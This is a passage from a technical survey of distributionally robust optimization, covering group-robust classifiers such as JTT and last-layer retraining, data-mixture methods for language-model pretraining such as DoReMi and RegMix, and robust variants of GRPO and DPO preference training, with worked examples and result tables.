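$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{group}}[\ell] \ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ \chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)\, \le\, r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell], \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2$$

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this radius is 81. The radius of 1/α − 1 from the section on divergence sets, which is 9 here, would be enough. A radius of 81 covers every group down to 1.2% of the population, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be.

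Even with a radius of 9, the bound can be loose:

| Part of the population | Share | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 10% | 1.0 |
| Majority group, ordinary cases | 80% | 0.2 |
| Majority group, hard cases | 10% | 2.0 |

The minority has a higher average loss than the majority, 1.0 compared with 0.4. But the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the majority's hard cases, which makes the bound 2.0. Training would therefore concentrate on those cases and ignore the minority. If the hard cases had a loss of 0.2 like the rest of the majority, the bound would be exactly 1.0, the minority's loss.

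A low enough worst-case loss also keeps the minority from shrinking. Suppose the minority's share of users starts above 10%, it supplies 20% of new users, and no group keeps more than 90% of its members per round. The minority's share then stays above 10% as long as it keeps at least 80% of its members per round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to verify in practice.

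Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion, with tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. A thousand people each tried one system on tweets in one dialect and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation based on their answers, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off. Nobody in the test really left the service, so it supports the claim about satisfaction better than the claim about growth over time. They also advise against using the method for loans, admissions or criminal justice, because the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

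### Using a first model's mistakes

The other methods look for a stand-in for the missing labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), use the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Repeat each listed example several times in the training data, and train a new model on the result with ERM.

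JTT needs group labels only in the validation data, to choose the number of epochs, the number of repeats and the regularization.

Mistakes can reveal groups because a briefly trained model often relies on the spurious attribute. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how well this should go. If the attribute matches the label in a fraction ρ of cases, and the model's prediction departs from the attribute in a fraction ε, the share of mismatched examples among the mistakes is

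$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although only 5% of all examples are mismatched. With ε = 0.2, it falls to 17%.

On Waterbirds, JTT's list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that the list had about 257 images, 46% of which showed a bird on the wrong background. Most of the others were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. These images helped too, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. So worst-group accuracy depends on how many examples of each group the list contains, not on which ones.

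The table gives worst-group accuracy as Liu and colleagues first reported it, with every method tuned on validation data with group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, but that figure is measured against a weak ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues gave ERM the same kind of tuning with a wider search, and it reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, within 1.5 points of JTT. JTT beats their ERM by more on MultiNLI (5 points) and CivilComments (8 points).

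Unlike JTT, CVaR DRO reselects its high-loss examples at every step. On Waterbirds, its selection kept changing and at times included only 20% of the worst group, while JTT's fixed list included nearly 90%. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's list every ten epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

### Adversaries and clusters

In adversarial reweighting, an adversary sets the weights of the examples, in the same kind of game as adversarial sampling. Lahoti and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* for data without recorded group labels.

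Which examples gain weight in training depends on how the adversary can set the weights. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) lets it choose each example's weight separately, up to a cap, which amounts to CVaR training. A neural network adversary computes weights from the examples' features, so it tends to give similar examples similar weights. This makes it easier to raise the weight of a recognizable group than that of scattered labelling errors, but the adversary will miss a group that its inputs don't distinguish.

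GEORGE uses no group labels. It trains a network with ERM, clusters the network's internal representations to find subclasses, and then trains a robust model with the clusters as groups. Garg and colleagues list its published worst-group accuracy as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, about 13 points higher than ERM on both datasets (63.3% and 40.3%). The accuracy on CelebA is still far below group DRO's 88.9%.

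### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned to recognize birds and still classify them by background, because its last layer gives the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting corrects only that layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on held-out data in which all groups count equally.

It uses the same validation labels as JTT, but to fit the model as well as to choose it. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its published worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are all within about 1.5 points of group DRO, which needs labels for the training data too.

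The held-out data matter most when a group is very small. Wang, Li and colleagues compared fitting the last layer on balanced training data with fitting it on balanced validation data, using the same features for both. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, it was 87.6% and 89.4%.

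Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features on one part of the data and the last layer on another. The method adds only one setting, the size of the split.

### Comparing methods with the same labels

Two methods from 2026 extend these ideas. ProME splits the training data in half according to how well the network's features support each example's label, then penalizes differences in loss between the halves. It saves several versions of the network during training, retrains the last layer of each on labelled validation data, and keeps the best. Garg and colleagues' neural classification tree (NCT) sends correctly and incorrectly classified examples to separate branches, each with its own output layer, and uses no group labels.

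The table arranges published worst-group accuracies by the group labels that each method uses. It includes three methods not described above. ExMap clusters heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data and infers groups from each network's confident mistakes on the half it was not trained on. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) as learning to predict groups from a small labelled set and then applying group DRO with the predicted groups.

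| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | – |
| | NCT | 88.0% | 86.1% | – |
| | ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| | XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Validation, to choose the model | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Validation, to fit and choose | SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
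| | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the figures come from different experiments. Reported figures for ERM on Waterbirds include 63.3% (Garg and colleagues), 69.1% (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*), 74.9% (Wang, Li and colleagues) and 85.5% (Idrissi and colleagues). This 22-point range is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

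In more informative, matched experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues trained four variants of ProME's first stage on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they retrained the last layer, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The variant without the penalty reached 90.7%, against 90.3% for the standard one. So on Waterbirds, most of the final accuracy comes from the labelled last-layer data and very little from the new way of inferring groups. ProME's lead on CivilComments is much larger, but its source is unclear because the differences between variants nearly vanished after retraining there too, in a shortened experiment.

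### Choosing a model without group labels

JTT and similar methods depend on group labels to choose the final model, although they are often described as working without them. Liu and colleagues tested choosing the model by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Without | CelebA, with labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
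| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Learning from Failure, an earlier method, also reweights one model's data according to where another model does poorly. Without labels, JTT loses its advantage and does about as well as the plain ERM that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence (60.0% and 41.1%). Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favor longer training and weaker regularization, which suit the large groups. If the first model then fits all the training data, JTT has no mistakes to list.

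A fairly small number of labels may be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough for 82.2%. (Liu and colleagues' caption attributes the drop to CelebA, but their figures and text point to Waterbirds.)

Accuracy on inferred groups is a better guide for choosing settings than average accuracy. Garg and colleagues choose NCT's settings by the lowest accuracy among its inferred groups, and they report that this closely tracks true worst-group accuracy. But the selection rule can't account for a group that the method fails to find. NCT relies on minority examples being hard to learn, and on a digit dataset with one rare digit, its worst-group accuracy was no better than ERM's (93.7% against 93.9%).

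The Waterbirds result also benefited somewhat from the validation set, which Garg and colleagues describe as balanced across groups, unlike the training set. This balance provides information about the shift even without group labels. A user whose validation data have the same imbalance as the training data lacks that information.

### With none, few or many labels

When group labels are missing, collecting some is usually the best use of effort. If that is impossible, ERM on class-balanced data is a reasonable start because it needs only class labels. A method that infers groups is also worth trying, but without group labels in the test data, nobody can tell whether it protected the groups that matter. The chi-square bound is an option if the user knows the smallest group's size and the data contain few errors.

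With a few hundred group labels, a sensible plan is to use them all on held-out data. One part of that data can be used to retrain the last layer. The rest, including about 100 examples of the smallest group, can be used to choose the settings and check the result.

Labelling only a first model's mistakes can reduce the number of labels needed to find examples from a rare group. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images but 19% of the mistakes on JTT's list. At those rates, finding 100 of them takes about 8,600 labels in a random sample and about 520 among the mistakes. These examples can be used for retraining but not for measuring accuracy, because the first model got all of them wrong.

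If most of the training data have group labels, subsampling and group DRO can also be used, and compared with last-layer retraining, which takes little compute. Choosing among the three still requires some group-labelled examples held out of training.

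## Choosing the data mixture for a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from text in many domains, such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Developers must choose each domain's share of the data before training, when most of the model's later uses are unknown, so the choice is a problem of distribution shift. Group DRO seems well suited to this problem because the data come with domain labels.

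### Worst topics instead of worst sentences

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding text from other domains can make a model worse. A model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. With nine news sentences added for every review sentence, the perplexity rose to 43, although the number of reviews in the training data stayed the same. The length of training was fixed, so the model made fewer passes over the reviews, which probably explains part of the increase.

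Using CVaR to train on the fifth of sentences with the highest loss made the model much worse, with a perplexity above 80. Such sentences can be garbled and unlike any realistic test data. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain, and let the worst-case distribution vary only in its topic proportions.

They also subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss, so that training would target the worst excess loss rather than topics that are hard for any model to predict, such as news. For the baseline, they estimated the lowest attainable loss on each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, the worst topic stays the same.

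With both changes, the perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the same mixture. It was also 4 points lower on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news and the model did poorly on reviews. When all the training text was reviews and the protection wasn't needed, guarding against the worst fifth of the topics raised perplexity by about 2 points.

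### How DoReMi sets the weights

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, kept the excess loss but used DRO to choose the data instead of to train the final model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model. The groups are the domains.
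3. Average the domain weights over all the training steps of the proxy, and discard the proxy.
4. Resample the dataset in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

Step 2 applies the usual group DRO update to the excess losses, then mixes in 0.1% of a uniform distribution so that no weight reaches zero. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, equal starting weights and, for simplicity, the same loss on every token in a domain. Each domain's multiplier is then the exponential of its excess loss.

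| Domain | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.426 |
| Books | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.316 |
| Code | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.258 |

The proxy already does better than the reference model on code, so the method sets the excess loss on code to zero. Group DRO on the raw losses would instead have given books the largest weight, 0.54.

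DoReMi sets each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative, then averages. If the proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.4 lower on the next, the average excess loss is 0.2, not zero. A domain can therefore gain weight because the two models do worse on different tokens, even if their average losses are equal.

### Results on The Pile

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. Its creators had set the default weights by judgement. Xie and colleagues used a reference model and a proxy model, each with 280 million parameters, to choose the weights for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

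DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of general web pages, from 11% to 61%, and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 26.6% on five question-answering and text-completion tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. The model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

Its loss was also lower than the baseline's on every domain, including those given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, and that training on the domains in between helps with the others.

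The gain depended heavily on the size of the proxy:

| Weights for the 8-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 20.0% |
| From a 70-million-parameter proxy | 21.1% |
| From a 150-million-parameter proxy | 22.5% |
| From a 280-million-parameter proxy | 26.6% |
| From a 1-billion-parameter proxy | 22.4% |

The well-known gain of 6.5 points is the best of four results, and the other three gains are between 1 and 2.5 points. The proxies also produced different mixtures. The largest proxy gave Pile-CC only 12% and gave the most weight, 33%, to another web collection, OpenWebText2, which got 10% from the 280-million-parameter proxy. It also gave abstracts from the medical database PubMed 15% instead of 1%. So the weights from one model size can help a larger model, but the dataset alone doesn't determine them.

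The largest proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains, but an ordinary model trained with the proxy's domain weights beat that model on 19 of them. Robust training was therefore useful for finding a mixture but not for producing the final model. Xie and colleagues also confirmed that subtracting a baseline loss matters. When they used the proxy's raw loss instead, the resulting mixture was worse than the default on every domain, even though the method targeted the domain with the highest loss.

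DoReMi gave weaker results on the second dataset, which has eight domains. The domain weights from one round were no better than equal weights. Weights from a second round, whose reference model was trained using the first round's domain weights, did about as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

DoReMi's weights are shares of tokens, and different tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A user with another tokenizer would at least need to recalculate the shares, and these experiments don't show whether the best mixture would stay the same. The weights also don't account for how much text is available. DoReMi raised the share of YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5%, or about 5 billion tokens in this training run. At roughly four bytes per token, that is more than twice the 7.5 gigabytes of subtitles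 in The Pile, so training would have had to repeat them.

### Independent comparisons

Another baseline, besides The Pile's default weights, is to sample equally from every domain. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared this baseline with several existing methods, including DoReMi. The experiments trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web text, books, code and papers. Each method did worse than equal sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, despite needing extra training runs.

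Chen and colleagues scored each method by its average perplexity over the domains, whereas DoReMi minimizes the worst excess loss, so the test doesn't show that DoReMi failed at its own objective. But most users care about the average, and equal shares require no computation. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the methods estimate the effect of training on one domain on the loss in the others. DoReMi's update in effect assumes that training on a domain helps only that domain, so it ignores how much training on books improves the model's predictions on web text.

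*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran DoReMi in new software and compared it with SlimPajama's natural proportions, in which web text makes up 83%. It also tested online data mixing (ODM), which adjusts the proportions while the main model trains. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and the proxy 0.5 billion. The table gives log perplexity, with an unweighted average over the seven domains.

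| Training tokens | Mixture | Whole corpus | Average over domains | Code (GitHub) | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | Natural | 4.22 | 3.81 | 2.64 | 4.78 |
| | DoReMi | 4.13 | 3.96 | 3.42 | 4.66 |
| | ODM | 4.24 | 3.72 | 2.70 | 4.61 |
| 30 billion | Natural | 3.58 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 5.33 |
| | DoReMi | 3.56 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 5.21 |
| | ODM | 3.43 | 3.24 | 2.26 | 4.75 |

With 6 billion tokens, DoReMi improved the whole-corpus figure because it did better on web text. But its perplexity on code more than doubled, from 14 to 31, even though the method is meant to protect every domain. With 30 billion tokens, it improved on six of the seven domains, though by less than ODM did. Books had the highest loss in every run, and ODM lowered that loss more than DoReMi did at both scales.

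Liang and colleagues also report higher scores for DoReMi on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four answer choices per question. Guessing gives 25%, and all the scores lie between 25% and 26.1%, so these differences are almost no evidence about which mixture is better.

### Rivals that measure the effect of a mixture

DoGE, one of the methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison, compares gradients and raises a domain's weight if a training step on that domain would also lower the loss on the others. It accounts for transfer between domains, which DoReMi does not, but it needs more memory. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes another method, left DoGE out of its experiment with 1-billion-parameter models for that reason.

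In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) dropped the worst-case objective. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, every one on a different random mixture, and fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture. They then used the regression to score many other mixtures and averaged the best 100. Training all 512 models took about 2% of the compute needed to train a single model with 1 billion parameters.

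This works only if mixtures rank in the same order at different scales. To check, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on new mixtures, using 25 times as many tokens per model. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is much stronger evidence of transfer across scale than there is for DoReMi, but it covers only one target, the loss on Pile-CC. Liu and colleagues report that RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute.

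The weights RegMix chooses depend on the target loss that its regression predicts. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), RegMix gives Pile-CC a weight of 0.87 and Wikipedia 0.02. Liu and colleagues justify their choice of target with their finding that loss on web text predicted performance on other tasks better than loss on Wikipedia did. The 2026 paper's own method spreads the weight more evenly, but its average accuracy was only slightly higher than RegMix's (48.5% against 48.2%). The 2026 paper also reports that DoReMi took 87 times as much compute as the paper's method and that DoReMi's weights fluctuated strongly during training.

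Work on mixtures has continued in other directions. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods such as DoReMi and RegMix need new training runs whenever the datasets change. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) averages the parameters of existing models instead of training a proxy for each candidate mixture, and comes with a corpus of 22 trillion tokens and recommended proportions. Researchers still use DoReMi as a baseline, for instance in TANDEM and *CausalMix* (2026), but this doesn't show that developers use minimax weights for the models they release.

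Equal shares and natural proportions are the first two mixtures to test on small models. DoReMi's weights can be a third, but the experiments since 2023 give no reason to adopt them without comparing them to the other two.

### Difficulty levels as groups in reasoning training

Researchers have also applied group DRO to a later stage of training, in which a model trains on problems with checkable answers. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model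 learns nothing from the problem.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort problems into groups by how often the model has recently found at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The groups change as the model improves. Two separate controllers, which they call adversaries, use these groups.

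*Prompt-GDRO* multiplies the advantages in each group by a weight that grows exponentially with the group's recent average loss. This is close to the usual group DRO update, except that it smooths the losses over time and caps the weights.

*Rollout-GDRO* leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes per problem, while keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues show that the training signal is least noisy when the number of answers is proportional to the square root of the group's variance. If two equally common groups have variances of 9 and 1, the best split is six answers per problem for the first and two for the second, which makes the variance of the combined signal 20% lower than with four each. The method is more a way to use compute efficiently than a protection against a worst case.

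They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so some of the difference may be luck. The only baseline was plain GRPO, and a simpler rule, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solves, might have achieved some of the same gain.

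It's also doubtful that Prompt-GDRO works by helping the worst group. The advantages for a problem add up to zero, so before the model has changed, the average GRPO loss is only a penalty for moving away from the initial model. It is the same whether one in four answers was correct or three in four. The weights therefore don't track the error rate directly. In practice they concentrated on problems that the model solved within eight attempts 60% to 90% of the time, or roughly 11% to 25% of the time per attempt if the attempts are independent. These problems are difficult but still provide some correct answers to learn from, whereas the hardest group provides almost none.

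A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark did measure the worst group, whose accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO over fixed problem classes, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues call this a toy study, and they haven't yet tested the two controllers together. The controllers also add bookkeeping: for the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes the advantages took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, compared with 0.04 for GRPO.

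## Fitting a language model to human preferences

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model further on people's judgements of its answers. These people are rarely a random sample of the model's eventual users, and some of their judgements are mistaken. Researchers have tried to guard against both problems with DRO.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each comparison in a preference dataset has a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response an annotator preferred. The usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, gives the two responses rewards r₁ and r₂. The probability that an annotator prefers the first response is then σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the first response's reward is higher by 1, for example, the annotator has about a 73% chance of preferring it.

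Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model, called the policy π, to produce responses with high rewards. A penalty of β times the KL divergence keeps π close to a reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. The best policy under the penalized objective determines the reward differences, so the loss can use the policy's own probabilities:

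$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. The margin m starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the margin rises to log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

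The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO compares two distributions over the model's answers, so it is not an ambiguity set, which contains distributions over the data. In the multiplier preferences of economics, the KL penalty applies to an adversary's choice of distribution, whereas here it applies to the model's departure from its old behaviour. A large β, the weight on the penalty, keeps the model near that behaviour whether or not new users want it.

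### People, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three things that can change between training and use:

- The mix of people. A model trained on the judgements of contractors in one country may serve users in another.
- The prompts. Users may ask about new subjects or phrase their questions differently.
- The labels, given the prompt and the responses. Annotators get tired, change their minds or disagree with each other, and developers increasingly use AI judges that make errors of their own.

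A method that guards against one of these changes can leave the model exposed to the others, or even make it more sensitive to them.

### The worst-off group of annotators

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{group } g}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)\right]$$

The algorithm updates the group weights as in ordinary group DRO, but it draws one comparison at a time and multiplies the loss by N/N_g, where N is the number of comparisons and N_g the number from that group. A group that supplies 5% of the data comes up in 5% of the draws, and each draw counts twenty times. The policy then takes a step weighted in the same way. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also belongs to the unrelated group relative policy optimization used in reasoning training.)

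Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work with rewards instead of losses, and don't need to know who belongs to which group. An expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between sorting the feedback into groups and fitting a reward model to each group. The policy then maximizes the lowest group reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u(x, y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

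If 80% of annotators prefer response A nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer it one time in ten, the pooled labels favour A 74% of the time. A single reward model trained on these labels therefore ranks A higher for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much reward a group loses this way. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. In a test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews regardless of length.

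The two methods differ in whether the model knows which group it is answering. Ramesh and colleagues add the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. They show that the policy that maximizes the worst group's penalized reward is then the same as the ordinary optimum, because the model doesn't have to trade one group's reward against another's. Robustness can still help when a group has little data or its preferences are hard to learn. MaxMin-RLHF trains a single policy that doesn't see the user's group, so raising one group's reward can lower another's.

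Using the raw loss also brings back the problem of irreducible noise. Worst-group training would concentrate on a group whose members split evenly on every comparison, even though no model can get that group's average loss below 0.69.

### A ball around the comparisons

When the groups are unknown, the ambiguity set can surround the whole dataset. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues introduced a KL version called Dr. DPO, and Xu and colleagues extended the approach to both KL (KLDPO) and Wasserstein distance (WDPO).

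For a KL set, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), as shown in the section on divergences. Suppose there are three comparisons and λ = 1, so each weight is proportional to 1 + e^(−m). The model is right about the third pair, but the annotator clicked the wrong button.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Equal weights | Worst-case weights | Best-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, model agrees | 2 | 0.13 | 33% | 5% | 62% |
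| Correct label, model undecided | 0 | 0.69 | 33% | 8% | 35% |
| Wrong label, model disagrees | −3 | 3.05 | 33% | 87% | 3% |

The mislabelled third pair receives 87% of the worst-case weight. Its share of the total gradient with respect to the margins is even larger, because the DPO loss is steepest where the margin is very negative. That share is 95%, compared with 61% under equal weights. If the third label had been correct and had come from an annotator whose views the model had not yet learned, the user would have wanted this extra weight.

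Some methods for noisy labels therefore do the opposite and reduce the weight of high-loss pairs. The last column of the table uses weights proportional to exp(−ℓ), which come from the *best-case* distribution near the data. The mislabelled pair's share of the push then drops to 11%. This is robust statistics in the sense of the first section, not DRO. The drawback is that correct labels from unusual annotators are also given less weight.

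Other methods model label errors explicitly. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) describes R3M, which treats corrupted labels as rare outliers when it fits the reward model. rDPO assumes that labels flip at a known rate and corrects for it. A method called "robust" may either raise or lower the weight of surprising comparisons, so users have to check which it does.

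A Wasserstein ambiguity set allows the comparisons themselves to change, rather than their weights. Text can't change by small amounts, so Jian and Yang use adversarial training to change the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Sahu and Wells penalize the gradient of the loss instead.

Kim and colleagues object to ambiguity sets that cover prompts, responses and labels together. The worst-case distribution in such a set can put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur, and the resulting optimization problem is often so hard that the published algorithms solve it only approximately.

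### Doubting only the labels

Kim and colleagues' own method, DPO-PRO, trusts the prompts and responses and puts an ambiguity set around each label. It needs a probability q that the first response is better, for instance the share of several annotators who chose it. Within a chi-square set of radius ρ, the worst-case probability is

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with the sign that goes against the model's current preference. Every pair keeps its original weight, so a mislabelled pair can't take over the training.

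Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first response and ρ is 0.1. If the model agrees with them, the worst-case probability is 0.56, and the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. If only 60% prefer it, the worst-case probability drops to 0.45 and the best margin is zero, so the model expresses no preference beyond the reference policy's. Apart from the cut-offs, the method adds √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of the margin to the ordinary loss, which penalizes confidence where the annotators were divided.

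When a pair has only one annotator, q is 0 or 1 and the square root is zero. DPO-PRO is then plain DPO and gives no protection against a wrong label, unless the user first replaces 1 with a value like 0.95.

Jian and Yang allow nature to flip each label with probability up to ρ, which gives the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) + \rho \max(m, 0)$$

Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while the robust loss with ρ at 5% is lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. For positive margins, the robust loss is identical to label smoothing, which trains on the recorded label with weight 0.95 and the opposite label with weight 0.05. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends label-only sets to rankings of several responses and reports that they help most when errors are severe at the top of the ranking.

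### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The table gives selected results from three of the methods. RTO (reinforced token optimization) is an RLHF method that rewards individual tokens. DRTO is its robust version, described below.

| Method | Model | Change between training and test | Baseline | Measure | Baseline → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | None | DPO | Win rate | 29.8% → 27.2–32.6% |
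| | | 30% of training labels flipped | DPO | Win rate | 28.2% → 27.0–27.8% |
| | | 60% of training labels flipped | DPO | Win rate | 21.8% → 22.0–24.1% |
| DRTO, chi-square | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Harder mathematics | RTO | Accuracy | 18.0% → 22.4% |
| | | Questions in Spanish | RTO | Accuracy | 66.0% → 66.8% |
| DRTO, chi-square | Qwen3 (8 billion) | New programming problems | RTO | Accuracy | 37.8% → 40.0% |
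| TPO | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | People, prompts and labels together | DPO | Worst-group accuracy | 76.4% → 79.9% |

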